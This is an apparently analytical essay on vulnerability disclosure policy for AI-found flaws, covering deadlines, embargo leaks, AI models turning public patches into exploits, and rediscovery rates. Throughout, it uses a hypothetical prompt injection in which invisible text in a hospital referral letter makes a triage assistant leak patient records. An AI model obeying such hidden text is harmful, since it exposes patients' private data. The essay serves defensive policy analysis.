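| Patches on day 83 | Day 113 | 30 days |
| Gets the grace period and patches on day 100 | Day 120 | 20 days |
| Has no patch by day 90 and no grace period | Day 90 | None |
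| Patches on day 5 a flaw that is under attack | Day 35 | 30 days |
| Has no patch by day 7 for a flaw under attack, and no grace period | Day 7 | None |

The extra 30 days give users time to install the patch. Lbath and colleagues cite measurements in which half of the vulnerable machines were patched after 27 days when software updated itself silently, and after 41 days when users updated it manually. Many users therefore still lack the patch when the details are published after 30 days. Waiting much longer would help less than it seems to, because attackers study patches and quickly work out what they fix, as Project Zero has seen. Installation matters little for a hosted triage assistant, so the researcher could spend the 30 days checking that slightly different letters no longer work.

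The strongest argument for publishing at once is that attacks are already under way, and the seven-day limit addresses it. Waiting 90 days instead of seven would then mostly hide the flaw from the people under attack, who could look for signs of a break-in or switch the product off if they knew about it.

### Whether deadlines work

By July 2025, vendors had either fixed the flaw or missed the deadline in 2,131 of the cases Project Zero had reported under its 90-day deadline. Project Zero had published 95 of those flaws without a patch, so, counting the grace period, vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases.

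The figures since February 2015, when the grace period began, are better evidence of how vendors behave. Of 1,927 flaws, vendors patched 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more in the next 14, and the team disclosed the other 60 unpatched. Vendors therefore fixed four-fifths of the flaws still unpatched at day 90 within two weeks, which suggests that they were working towards the date. The team also saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years and another double the frequency of its security updates. None of this comes from an experiment, and vendors might hurry even without a deadline because Google's researchers write careful reports.

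A threat to publish works only if vendors believe it, and they have less reason to believe it after a deadline passes without publication. Project Zero has extended its deadlines in only ten of 2,103 cases, but four of those were flaws under attack, whose vendors should have had seven days to fix them and got between 23 and 101. Anthropic has had more trouble keeping to its own deadlines. When it announced the shorter periods, it admitted that it had let the existing 90-day deadline pass on some serious flaws without publishing them, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

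The objection to any fixed deadline is that users suffer for their vendor's failure. Customers exposed to those 95 unpatched flaws were worse off on publication day than they would have been with a few more weeks of silence. Project Zero answers that they lost little, because the patch usually followed soon after, and that everyone gained from faster vendors. This is a reasonable tradeoff when exploits are hard to build. But if the exploit is a letter that anyone can copy, the researcher has more reason to publish a warning on the deadline and withhold the exact words.

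### How long vendors take, and how often they fix anything

Lbath and colleagues tested whether vendors use the time they are given, looking at a much wider set of companies. They sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative and measured the time from report to release for the flaws that vendors fixed. The median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Reports of new flaws more than doubled in 2026, yet vendors kept roughly the same pace. The latest quarter may be an exception, with a median of 148 days, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

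The Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days, and the typical vendor finishes shortly before that deadline. More than half of those fixes took longer than 90 days, whereas Project Zero gets about 85% of its fixes within 90. Vendors may work to whatever deadline they have, in which case some of the extra time in a longer deadline only delays the start of work. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because the two programmes report different kinds of flaws to different companies.

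A vendor can move much faster, as Google has with its Chrome browser. It fixed vulnerabilities reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days. Few companies selling hospital software could match Chrome's large paid team and automatic updates.

These medians include only fixed flaws. Many reports never lead to a fix, and the share that do depends heavily on how they are submitted. Outside maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of the flaws that researchers selected and checked before reporting, and 5 to 26% of those that organisations reported in bulk. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws, had 82 of its 87 findings fixed. Of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, 165 had led to a fix by November 2026.

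The review warns that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the gap can't be attributed to the way of reporting alone. Some of Anthropic's reports were also quite new when they were counted. But bulk reports had a poor record before language models existed. The automatic testing system syzbot sent 8,387 reports about the Linux kernel from 2019 to 2023, and maintainers fixed 26% within 90 days.

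The researcher with the doctored letter has one report, a demonstration that works every time and a paying vendor that owns the code. Most bulk reports are made under worse conditions. A researcher who sends the same vendor 200 machine-written findings should expect much less from a deadline, because the threat of publication doesn't give the vendor more engineers to read them.

### The secret will hold

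An embargo can fail because someone breaks it. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, published on November 17, 2026 by a security specialist who writes as Space Rogue, describes one case. His employer, Semgrep, had advance notice of a serious flaw, which he does not name, and had prepared protections and customer notices for the announcement. Others then published a blog post about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue blames companies that want to be first with the news. He has a grievance of his own, since Semgrep competes for the same attention, but he has supported full disclosure for decades and is not a natural defender of secrecy.

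Six hours is a small part of an embargo, but these were the worst hours to lose, because attackers had the details of the vulnerability while customers had no patch to install.

The PHP embargo broke down over a longer period. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) traces the last two days. The flaws' CVE numbers leaked on October 20, two days before the planned release. PHP announced that patches were coming and moved their release up by a day. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of the attack. Early the next morning, Chainguard, a software package distributor that had received the patch under the embargo, released versions containing the fix more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could then study the patch while most PHP users waited for it.

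Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he acted because attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation called this a unilateral break of the embargo and said it had found no working public exploit. Both could be right, since attackers can use a flaw without a public exploit. According to InfoQ, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, and Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts before the release. Some attackers therefore knew something before the CVE numbers leaked. That was a stronger reason to bring everyone's release forward than for one distributor to protect its own customers and leave the others a fix to reverse-engineer.

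Older embargoes also tended to fail near the end. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky coordinated a repair of the system that translates website names into network addresses, and a company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches. In January 2018 the embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, broke six days early after months of preparation. These are famous cases, so we can't tell from them how often secrets leak. But late leaks make sense, because coordinators bring in more people as the release approaches.

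The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of organisations that know about the vulnerability. Suppose each organisation in an embargo has a 2% chance of leaking, independently of the others. With four organisations, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. With 50, it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher tells only the vendor, the model developer and a coordinator, the vulnerability will probably stay secret. If the vendor then plans to warn every hospital privately, it should assume the warning will leak and have a patch or workaround ready first. Partly for this reason, Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with affected third parties.

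Secrecy also slows the repair. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, points out that maintainers working under an embargo cannot use their public code store, their usual automatic tests or reviewers from outside the team. He thinks most leaks happen because a tired volunteer forgets one of many steps. He praises curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, for moving reports of low and medium severity into the open. Bressers calls his predictions speculation and concedes that a critical flaw left in public for months might help attackers. His argument is persuasive for minor bugs, but the letter that exposes patient records is not a minor bug. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, goes further, arguing that confidentiality matters far less now that attackers can run the same models. That claim depends on how often two people find the same flaw.

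PHP offers one rough comparison between keeping flaws secret and making them public. Two days after the PHP2Shell patches, another serious PHP flaw became public without a fix. The patch took about four weeks, compared with ten for the embargoed PHP2Shell flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The second flaw may have been easier to fix, and users spent those four weeks exposed to anyone who read the news. The extra time for PHP2Shell didn't guarantee a good patch either, since the November release also completed a PHP2Shell fix that had turned out to be partial (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

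### Proposals for a flood of reports

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. In October, two companies that have a stake in coordination responded by defending it.

In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), Emily Fox of Red Hat argues that the speed of AI cannot replace a process built on human trust. "Vulnpocalypse" is a popular name for the surge of flaws found by AI. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), which appears to be a Spanish version of the post, adds that specialists must still confirm findings, judge their impact and develop reliable fixes. Red Hat sells supported versions of open-source software, so it benefits from hearing about flaws before the public does.

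The claim about specialists is getting weaker. Lbath and colleagues judge that AI agents already confirm flaws about as accurately as experts, and that the best agents also patch them about as well. The claim about trust is better supported. In 2024, PHP's developers had several possible fixes but had not agreed on which one to ship, and finding bugs faster would not have helped them agree.

OpenAI's plan has five stages, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out:

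1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Distributors, hosting companies and security vendors get a head start to prepare protections.
3. Governments join.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, everyone helps users install it.

Maintainers decide who hears about the flaw first based on how well an organisation can protect others, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The participants reconsider the schedule if the flaw leaks, if attackers use it or if work on the fix stalls.

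OpenAI sells models that find such flaws and expects to find many more, so it would benefit from a process that treats AI companies as partners in every serious case. Its programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, had reported 2,118 flaws by November, and maintainers had fixed 24% of them. To deal with the problem that the PHP case exposed, the plan would tell most organisations only when a fix is nearly ready. But a distributor with early access broke the PHP embargo, and the plan would give distributors early access again.

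It also sets no deadline. OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long the secret period should last. Reconsidering the schedule when work stalls is better than leaving everything to the vendor, but somebody has to decide that work has stalled, and the vendor will usually have an explanation for the delay. A researcher can settle this before accepting the embargo by agreeing on a publication date, and an earlier one in case of attacks. Space Rogue similarly advises companies that dislike an embargo's terms to negotiate a different timeline or stay out.

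## What an announcement tells an attacker

During an embargo, the researcher can still tell the public some facts, such as which product has a flaw. Each fact helps hospitals decide what to switch off, but it also narrows the attackers' search. How much it narrows the search depends on the fact and on the attackers' tools, which have improved greatly since Schneier and Culp argued about exploits in 2001.

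### Levels of detail

An announcement can contain anything from a bare statement that a flaw exists to a working exploit.

| What the public learns | In the hospital example | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Some AI health product has a serious flaw | Work out which product, then find the flaw |
| The product | It is this triage assistant | Search the whole assistant |
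| The type of flaw | It is prompt injection | Try different sentences in different places |
| The fix | The vendor now removes invisible text from uploads | Infer what the text could do, and find a hospital without the fix |
| A full description | Invisible text in a letter can extract records or lower a rating | Write the text |
| A working exploit | The letter itself | Upload it |

Researchers can estimate how much each fact in an announcement helps an attacker by giving it to an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a task, and counting how often the agent succeeds. *CyberGym* (2025), a collection of such tests, has four levels. At the first, the agent gets only the vulnerable software's code. The next three add, in turn, a description of the flaw, a record of the crash it causes, and the fix.

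*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports an early experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their published descriptions and 7% when it didn't. Without descriptions, it identified the right flaw a third of the time when given five tries, but it could exploit only one of those it identified, so the descriptions helped it exploit flaws as well as find them. *CVE-Bench* (2025) found a smaller difference for web applications, where agents exploited up to 25% of flaws with a description and up to 13% without. One agent did better without descriptions because it looked around and found easier flaws than the ones described.

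*CyberBinGym* (2026) tested newer agents on compiled programs instead of readable source code. Giving them the patched program as well as the vulnerable one raised the share of flaws they could trigger from 55 to 90%, and the share they could fully exploit from 10 to 25%. Written descriptions helped much less reliably. One agent used a description to build an exploit it had otherwise missed, but another's success rate fell from 24 to 20%. A description may add little for an agent that can already compare the two versions. A vendor that releases a patch with a deliberately vague note therefore still gives attackers a good deal of help.

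### Why a fix exposes the flaw

If a bug in a hospital's AI assistant lets a patient open someone else's file by changing a number in the web address, the vendor can fix it by adding a line of code that checks whether the file belongs to the person asking for it. Anyone who compares the old code with the new will see the added check and know what to try at every hospital that still runs the old version.

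The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and users receiving it. For open-source software, the gap often begins before the release, because developers put the fix in their public repository while they prepare the new version. For closed software, it usually begins when the vendor ships the patch, since attackers can then compare the patched program with the old one. A vendor that fixes a product running on its own servers, without publishing the code, leaves almost no gap.

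Finding a flaw by comparing software before and after a patch used to take scarce expertise. In a 2026 test, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. According to The Decoder, the first Firefox exploit was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before the patched browser shipped. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, so most attackers could not have used it.

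A fix can also lead people to flaws in other products. According to a June 2026 post on the oss-sec mailing list, researchers building an exploit found that Microsoft IIS, Envoy and Pingora, which also handle web traffic, were vulnerable too. They notified the maintainers but published defensive advice without waiting for every patch, because people could now turn a published fix into an exploit so quickly. Envoy's patch came later.

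### Project Zero's early notices

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of much smaller announcements. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out. It keeps the technical details private for as long as the 90+30 rule requires.

Tim Willis, who announced the trial, said its main purpose was to shorten what he called the upstream patch gap. A phone maker may use a chip maker's software, for example. When the chip maker fixes a flaw, phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in its own update. An early notice prompts the phone maker to start asking questions. Willis also hoped that the published dates would let anyone follow a fix from the first report to a user's device. He denied that the notices would help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but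 conceded that some vendors would get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they could fix.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure the new policy puts on vendors but thought that notices without an indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google gains when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products.

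The trial was still running in late 2026. Google Project Zero's tracker does not clearly confirm Schneier's worry. On November 3, 33 of the 44 open reports still within their deadlines concerned Apple, but five of the six that had passed their deadlines without a fix concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. The hoped-for tracking of fixes to users' devices has gone less well. Of the 57 closed reports on the tracker's 2026 page, 46 list "unknown" as the date when the first user's device was protected.

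It is harder to judge whether the notices help attackers, because the tracker doesn't record attacks. Some of its product names are quite specific. Twenty-five of the Apple entries list "Image Codecs", the software that decodes pictures, and so many reports about one component suggest that it contains more flaws. But attackers have targeted image decoders for years, and turning that clue into an exploit takes a lot of work.

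Naming a product in an announcement tells an attacker more when the product is small. Patients can give the triage assistant text only by typing a message or uploading a document, so an attacker who knows that the assistant has a serious flaw can try both in an afternoon. A notice modelled on Project Zero's would therefore be riskier for this assistant than for macOS. It would also be of little use to hospitals, since it would not tell them what to switch off.

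### From a hint to an exploit

The best-known evidence that a hint is now enough for an attacker is the developer's account that Schneier relayed. It concerns cohttp, an open-source library that handles web traffic for OCaml programs. In August 2026 its maintainer, Anil Madhavapeddy, received a private report of a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor request files outside the folder a web server is supposed to share.

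In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes asking an AI agent to examine how the affected library handled file paths, before he had studied the fix in detail. One model refused because of its security restrictions. Another, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, found several related problems, and his agent built a working exploit in under a minute. He then posted the fix publicly so that more people could review it. About ten minutes later, his own website began receiving requests that matched the bug's pattern.

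The timing of the second discovery could be a coincidence, which one site's logs can't rule out, because automated scanners constantly try path traversal on websites all over the internet. Even if attackers did copy the fix, the case doesn't show that embargoes have stopped working, although Madhavapeddy concludes that it does and the developer Simon Willison, whom Schneier quotes, agrees. The usual procedure is to prepare a fix in private, but Madhavapeddy posted this one in public on August 14, according to KIberblick's *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (2026), and by his own account released the new version on August 22. Attackers could read the fix for eight days before users could install it, which is an argument for keeping fixes private until the release is ready.

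The agent's success is more worrying, because it didn't need the fix. But Madhavapeddy's rough hint was more precise than most public notices. He knew which library had the flaw, where in the code to look and what kind of mistake to expect. Someone who had heard only that an OCaml library had a serious flaw would have had much more code to search.

Madhavapeddy also collected cases in which attackers acted on a published description. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, nine hours after the advisory came out, although nobody had published an exploit. The first attempt on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, came after 20 hours. He chose these cases because they were fast, so they don't show how often attackers act this quickly.

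### Epoch AI's Firefox test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran the more controlled Firefox test that Lbath and colleagues describe. Its report, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 30, 2026), found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had exploited six successive releases of Firefox, which were all the versions released between September 17 and October 26.

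The researchers wanted to imitate an attacker with little skill. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they gave the model one Firefox version, simple tools and everything public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it worked alone from there. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model still recognised which ones concerned security. It had 48 hours for each version, and an attempt succeeded if merely visiting a web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer. The fastest success took 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing.

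That price excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. That is roughly $17,000 per release. A first-time attacker would probably pay more than $1,000 but could skip some of the research.

The published fixes were also not enough by themselves, because attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla patched that flaw on October 27 after Epoch AI reported it, so the same approach should now be harder. The team spent about as much trying to attack Google's Chrome and failed, but Ament and colleagues warn that a better model or better instructions might succeed.

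The need for a second flaw fits Project Zero's argument that one published flaw is only one link in a chain. But Project Zero assumed that putting the chain together takes people with rare skills, and here a model that anyone can download did it without help. Although both browsers now update every week, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours can still finish before many fixes arrive.

### What attackers have done so far

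Records of real attacks are much less alarming. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, examined 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI. By the end of June 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same as the rate for all flaws. With so few cases, the count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of newly catalogued flaws, down from 1.9% a year earlier. That share can fall even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before, because the number of catalogued flaws has more than doubled.

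These figures are better evidence of how dangerous AI-found flaws are than of how much a hint helps. They are still a useful starting point, because a catalogue entry usually includes at least a short description and attackers have not visibly used most of those flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for finding flaws, had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published CVE entries, so most of what such programmes find is not yet public. The programmes were also new when these figures were reported. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Glasswing started in April and similar projects at Microsoft and OpenAI in May.

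The speed of attacks has not clearly changed either. Lbath and colleagues measured a median delay of a few days between a flaw's CVE record and its CISA listing, and that delay has not shortened since 2022. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record, compared with one to two days from 2020 to 2025.

Other counts seem to contradict this. VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that the median time to a CISA listing fell in 2025, and that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146. Mandiant, another security company, puts the average time from patch to first attack at 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and five days in 2023. By its count, the first attack in 2025 came an average of seven days before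 the patch.

The groups disagree partly because they count different flaws. Lbath and colleagues included only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their record. If attackers exploit seven flaws after 1, 3, 5, 120, 200, 300 and 400 days, the median is 120 days for all seven but three days for those exploited within 90 days. VulnCheck's figure includes attacks on older flaws, so it can fall substantially while the figure for quick attacks stays the same.

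Mandiant's negative average means that many attackers exploited flaws before the patch came out, having found them on their own or learned of them in some other way. Madhavapeddy cites the figure as a sign of how fast exploitation has become, but it doesn't show that attackers copy fixes faster, because an attack that comes before the patch can't have used it. The figure is evidence against relying on secrecy for too long.

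### Why the tests and the records differ

The tests measure what a determined person could do, while the records count only the attacks that somebody noticed. They can both be accurate if most attackers have no need to hurry. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. An attacker who can still break in through an older flaw gains little by rushing to exploit one that has just been patched.

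VulnCheck's data end in June, and the latest records in the CISA analysis date from mid-July, before Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August. The records therefore provide almost no evidence about a period in which anyone could download a model able to do what Epoch AI's test showed.

Some attacks also never reach a catalogue, because someone whose browser silently sends a file to an attacker may not notice. Lbath and colleagues say the records can't yet show whether defenders have kept up with the new tools, attackers have not used them widely, or attackers have used them in ways the catalogues miss. The first would be much more reassuring than the second, because attackers can change their habits quickly.

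The average rate is also a poor guide for a single decision. Most catalogued flaws are hard to exploit, affect few people or offer attackers nothing they want. A flaw that anyone can use to obtain hospital records is more attractive than the typical one, so the researcher shouldn't assume that its chance of attack after publication is only 1.4%.

### Why AI flaws are easier to copy

Even with a full description of an ordinary software flaw, an attacker may need days of engineering to exploit it. They must make the program fail in exactly the right way and get past its other defences, which is why Epoch AI's model needed many hours. A prompt injection or jailbreak, however, is written in ordinary language. After reading that invisible text in a referral letter can extract patient records, an attacker can write a version in minutes and keep changing it until it works. A researcher who quotes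 the hidden sentence as an example has published the whole exploit.

A researcher may be tempted to include too much, because a screenshot of the conversation is the most convincing proof that an AI flaw is real, and it usually shows the input. The researcher could instead show only the assistant's answer, with the patients' details removed, and have a coordinator vouch for the rest.

A hosted model gives defenders some advantages. Outsiders can't see the vendor's code before or after a fix, so they can't compare versions. They also can't practise in private, as they could with a copy of Firefox, because every attempt reaches the vendor's servers. Staff there can look for uploads with hidden text and block the accounts that send them. A vendor that expects an announcement should have this monitoring ready beforehand.

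Once the vendor has fixed a hosted model, publishing the input that exploited it is fairly safe for that product, as long as slight rewording doesn't make the input work again. It may still work on other companies' models and on downloaded copies of open-weight models.

### What withholding detail still buys

Withholding details still keeps out attackers who won't work out how to exploit the flaw themselves. Many only copy published exploits, and without one they may move on to another target. This protection can last for months if the flaw is complicated and few people care about the product.

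Once a fix or a precise description is public, defenders have little time against a capable attacker. The cases from 2026 suggest planning for between a few minutes and two days. The shortest figure, ten minutes, comes from one website. The marimo and Langflow attacks came within a day, and GLM 5.3 had two days for each Firefox release. A vague notice about a large product should give defenders longer, since the attacker still has to search the whole product. Saying nothing works only until somebody else finds the flaw or leaks it.

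The few hours or days before attackers catch up are useful only if defenders act in that time. The hospital's IT staff can switch off uploads within minutes of reading the message, so even a short delay can protect many patients. If the fix needs a month of testing, a vague notice won't delay attackers for that long, and the vendor should keep the fix itself secret until hospitals can install it.

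The researcher should match the detail in any public notice to what people can do about the vulnerability that day, and send the notice on a Tuesday morning, when IT staff are at work, rather than on a Friday evening.

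## How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping quiet about the triage assistant's flaw protects patients only until someone else uploads a letter with a hidden sentence in it, which could take days or years. Rauch thought that someone else eventually finds most flaws. Several groups have since measured how often this happens, and their estimates range from below 1% of flaws in three months to about a third.

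### What counts as rediscovery

Rediscovery means that a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. Two finders are not independent if one heard a rumour about the flaw from the other. Deciding whether they found the same flaw takes some judgement, but a sensible test is whether one fix removes both problems.

People use "rediscovery rate" for figures that measure three different things. It also matters who the second finder is. A message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a debate on the oss-security mailing list, points out that another honest researcher sends the maintainer a duplicate report, while an attacker starts using the flaw during the embargo.

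The easiest measure of rediscovery is the duplicate rate, the share of reported flaws that another honest finder also reports before the patch, because vendors have these reports on file. A group that keeps flaws secret can measure how many of them other people find and make public. Hostile rediscovery is the share of flaws that attackers find on their own while the vendor is still working on a patch. This rate matters to people an attack could harm, such as hospital patients, but it is the hardest to measure because attackers don't report what they find.

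If a vendor receives reports of 100 different flaws, and a second researcher also reports 12 of them before the patches are ready, the duplicate rate is 12%. That rate would be the same whether attackers had found two of the 100 flaws or 30, because it only counts reports made to the vendor.

### Rescorla's doubt

Rescorla, who suspected that looking for flaws was a waste of effort, made the first serious attempt to estimate the rate in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). He compared reporting a flaw with keeping quiet about it. If the finder reports it, attackers learn of it when the patch comes out and attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case, attackers exploit it secretly until somebody notices, and then the same wave of public attacks follows.

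Let p be the chance of rediscovery, S the harm from the secret attacks and W the harm from the public wave of attacks. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if p × (S + W) is greater than W. If the secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as the public wave, p must exceed 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. Rescorla treated every rediscovery as hostile, which overstates the benefit of reporting, and he still doubted that reporting was worthwhile.

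He had no direct count of rediscoveries, so he estimated p, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw within a year, from how quickly a program's remaining flaws were running out in a public catalogue. If a program contains thousands of flaws and people find them in random order, a second finder will rarely hit the same one. On the most generous reading of the data, half of a program's flaws came to light every two and a half years, or about 24% a year. But he couldn't rule out that the number remaining was hardly shrinking, which would put p close to zero, so the estimate is too wide to settle much.

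The weak point is the assumption that people find flaws in random order. On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study. His paper had already conceded that some flaws are so obvious that people find them repeatedly, while many others may go undiscovered for years.

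### The first count

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment looked for actual cases of people finding the same flaw independently. Microsoft's security bulletins name the people who reported a flaw, sometimes more than one. Ozment checked the reporters' announcements or wrote to them to make sure they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws from 2002 to 2004 for which Microsoft credited anyone, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders.

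With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 12%, or higher still if Microsoft failed to credit some later reporters. Reports also stop once a patch is out, because nobody gains much from reporting a fixed flaw. The patches for the 14 flaws took a median of about 110 days, and one took 758, so a second finder had plenty of time to find some of them.

Ozment's count showed that rediscovery is not negligible, and the explanation for it has held up even better than the count. People find the same flaws because they use similar tools, because the security-critical part of a product may be small, and because many of them start looking when a new kind of flaw or target becomes fashionable. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in software libraries that process images. New products also have obvious flaws that many users will run into.

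### A private stock of exploits

The lowest well-known figure comes from a very different collection, 207 exploits that a private research group built between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart, of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied them in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). The group, which they call BUSBY, kept most of its flaws secret. They checked which of those flaws other people had later found and made public.

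*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study, estimates how quickly the vulnerabilities in a private stock become public. An owner who checked the stock once a year and discarded everything that had become public would discard 5.76% in the median year. An owner who checked every 90 days would discard a median of 0.87% each time. If the owner never discarded anything, about 40% of the stock would be public by the end of the 14 years studied.

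The report that gives the 5.76% figure, often quoted as the chance that a secret flaw will become public within a year, also contains evidence for a higher number. From 127 exploits whose fate and starting date were clear, it estimates that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. At a steady rate, that means about 13% become public each year. A quarter became public within about 18 months.

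The two results differ partly because the yearly count also includes flaws whose fate was unknown and flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. Both figures are also medians. The yearly results varied a lot, and the 90-day median gives little information about the occasional bad quarter. A researcher should therefore not rely on the 0.87% to estimate the risk for one flaw.

Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days, thought even the longer estimate was too optimistic. He told Motherboard, for its article *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that the average shelf life he had seen was closer to one year, and three years at most. He gave no data, and his customers may want different kinds of flaws.

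The study also can't show how many attackers had found BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, as BUSBY did. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about spy agencies. Critics of government secrecy want to know how often a rival agency secretly finds the same flaw, but the study counts only flaws that became public.

### Duplicates in Chrome, Android and Firefox

Herr, Schneier and Morris made the largest of these counts in *Taking Stock* (2017), using the bug records of four open-source products. They included mainly flaws of high or critical severity and counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. One of those parties could be Google's own security staff or testing system.

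| Product | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate | Duplicate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. In a version published that July, the rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher. The authors had trusted the label "duplicate" in Chrome's database, but many of those entries came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same bug twice, and some from one person reporting twice. For the revision, they checked Chrome's duplicates by hand.

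The low figure for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, probably reflects poor records. Its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, went unnoticed for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL credits only the Google researcher, so the count omits the best-known rediscovery in the field.

Three or more people sometimes find the same flaw. Among flaws with at least one duplicate report, about a fifth of those in Chrome had more than one, compared with around 30% in Android and Firefox. One flaw had 11 duplicates. Less severe flaws seem more likely to have duplicates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, told researchers that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

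More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. In Chrome, 6.9% of all flaws had been rediscovered after one month and 9.5% after three. In Android, the figures were 13.9% and 20.2%. This seems to weaken the case for a 90-day embargo, because most of the risk seems to come long before the deadline.

Part of the decline in duplicate reports over time comes from how the data were collected. Duplicates stop when the patch comes out, and many flaws are patched within weeks. Suppose 100 flaws each have the same small probability of attracting a duplicate every week, and the vendor fixes half of them within a month. The second month will then contain about half as many duplicates, even though the risk to an unpatched flaw hasn't changed. The figures are therefore good evidence that rediscovery can happen quickly, but much weaker evidence that a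 flaw which has stayed secret for a month is now fairly safe.

### Why the older figures differ

Herr and colleagues disagreed openly with RAND's figures, especially the 90-day one. Most of the gap has ordinary explanations.

Three differences would make RAND's figure lower than the one from the bug records. BUSBY's researchers were specialists looking for flaws they could turn into reliable exploits, while the bug records contain everything that anyone reported, including flaws an automatic tool could find. About 60% of BUSBY's flaws were in closed software, mostly Microsoft's, where outsiders can't read the source code. And the bug records count a duplicate once a second person emails the vendor, while a flaw leaves BUSBY's stock only when someone makes it public.

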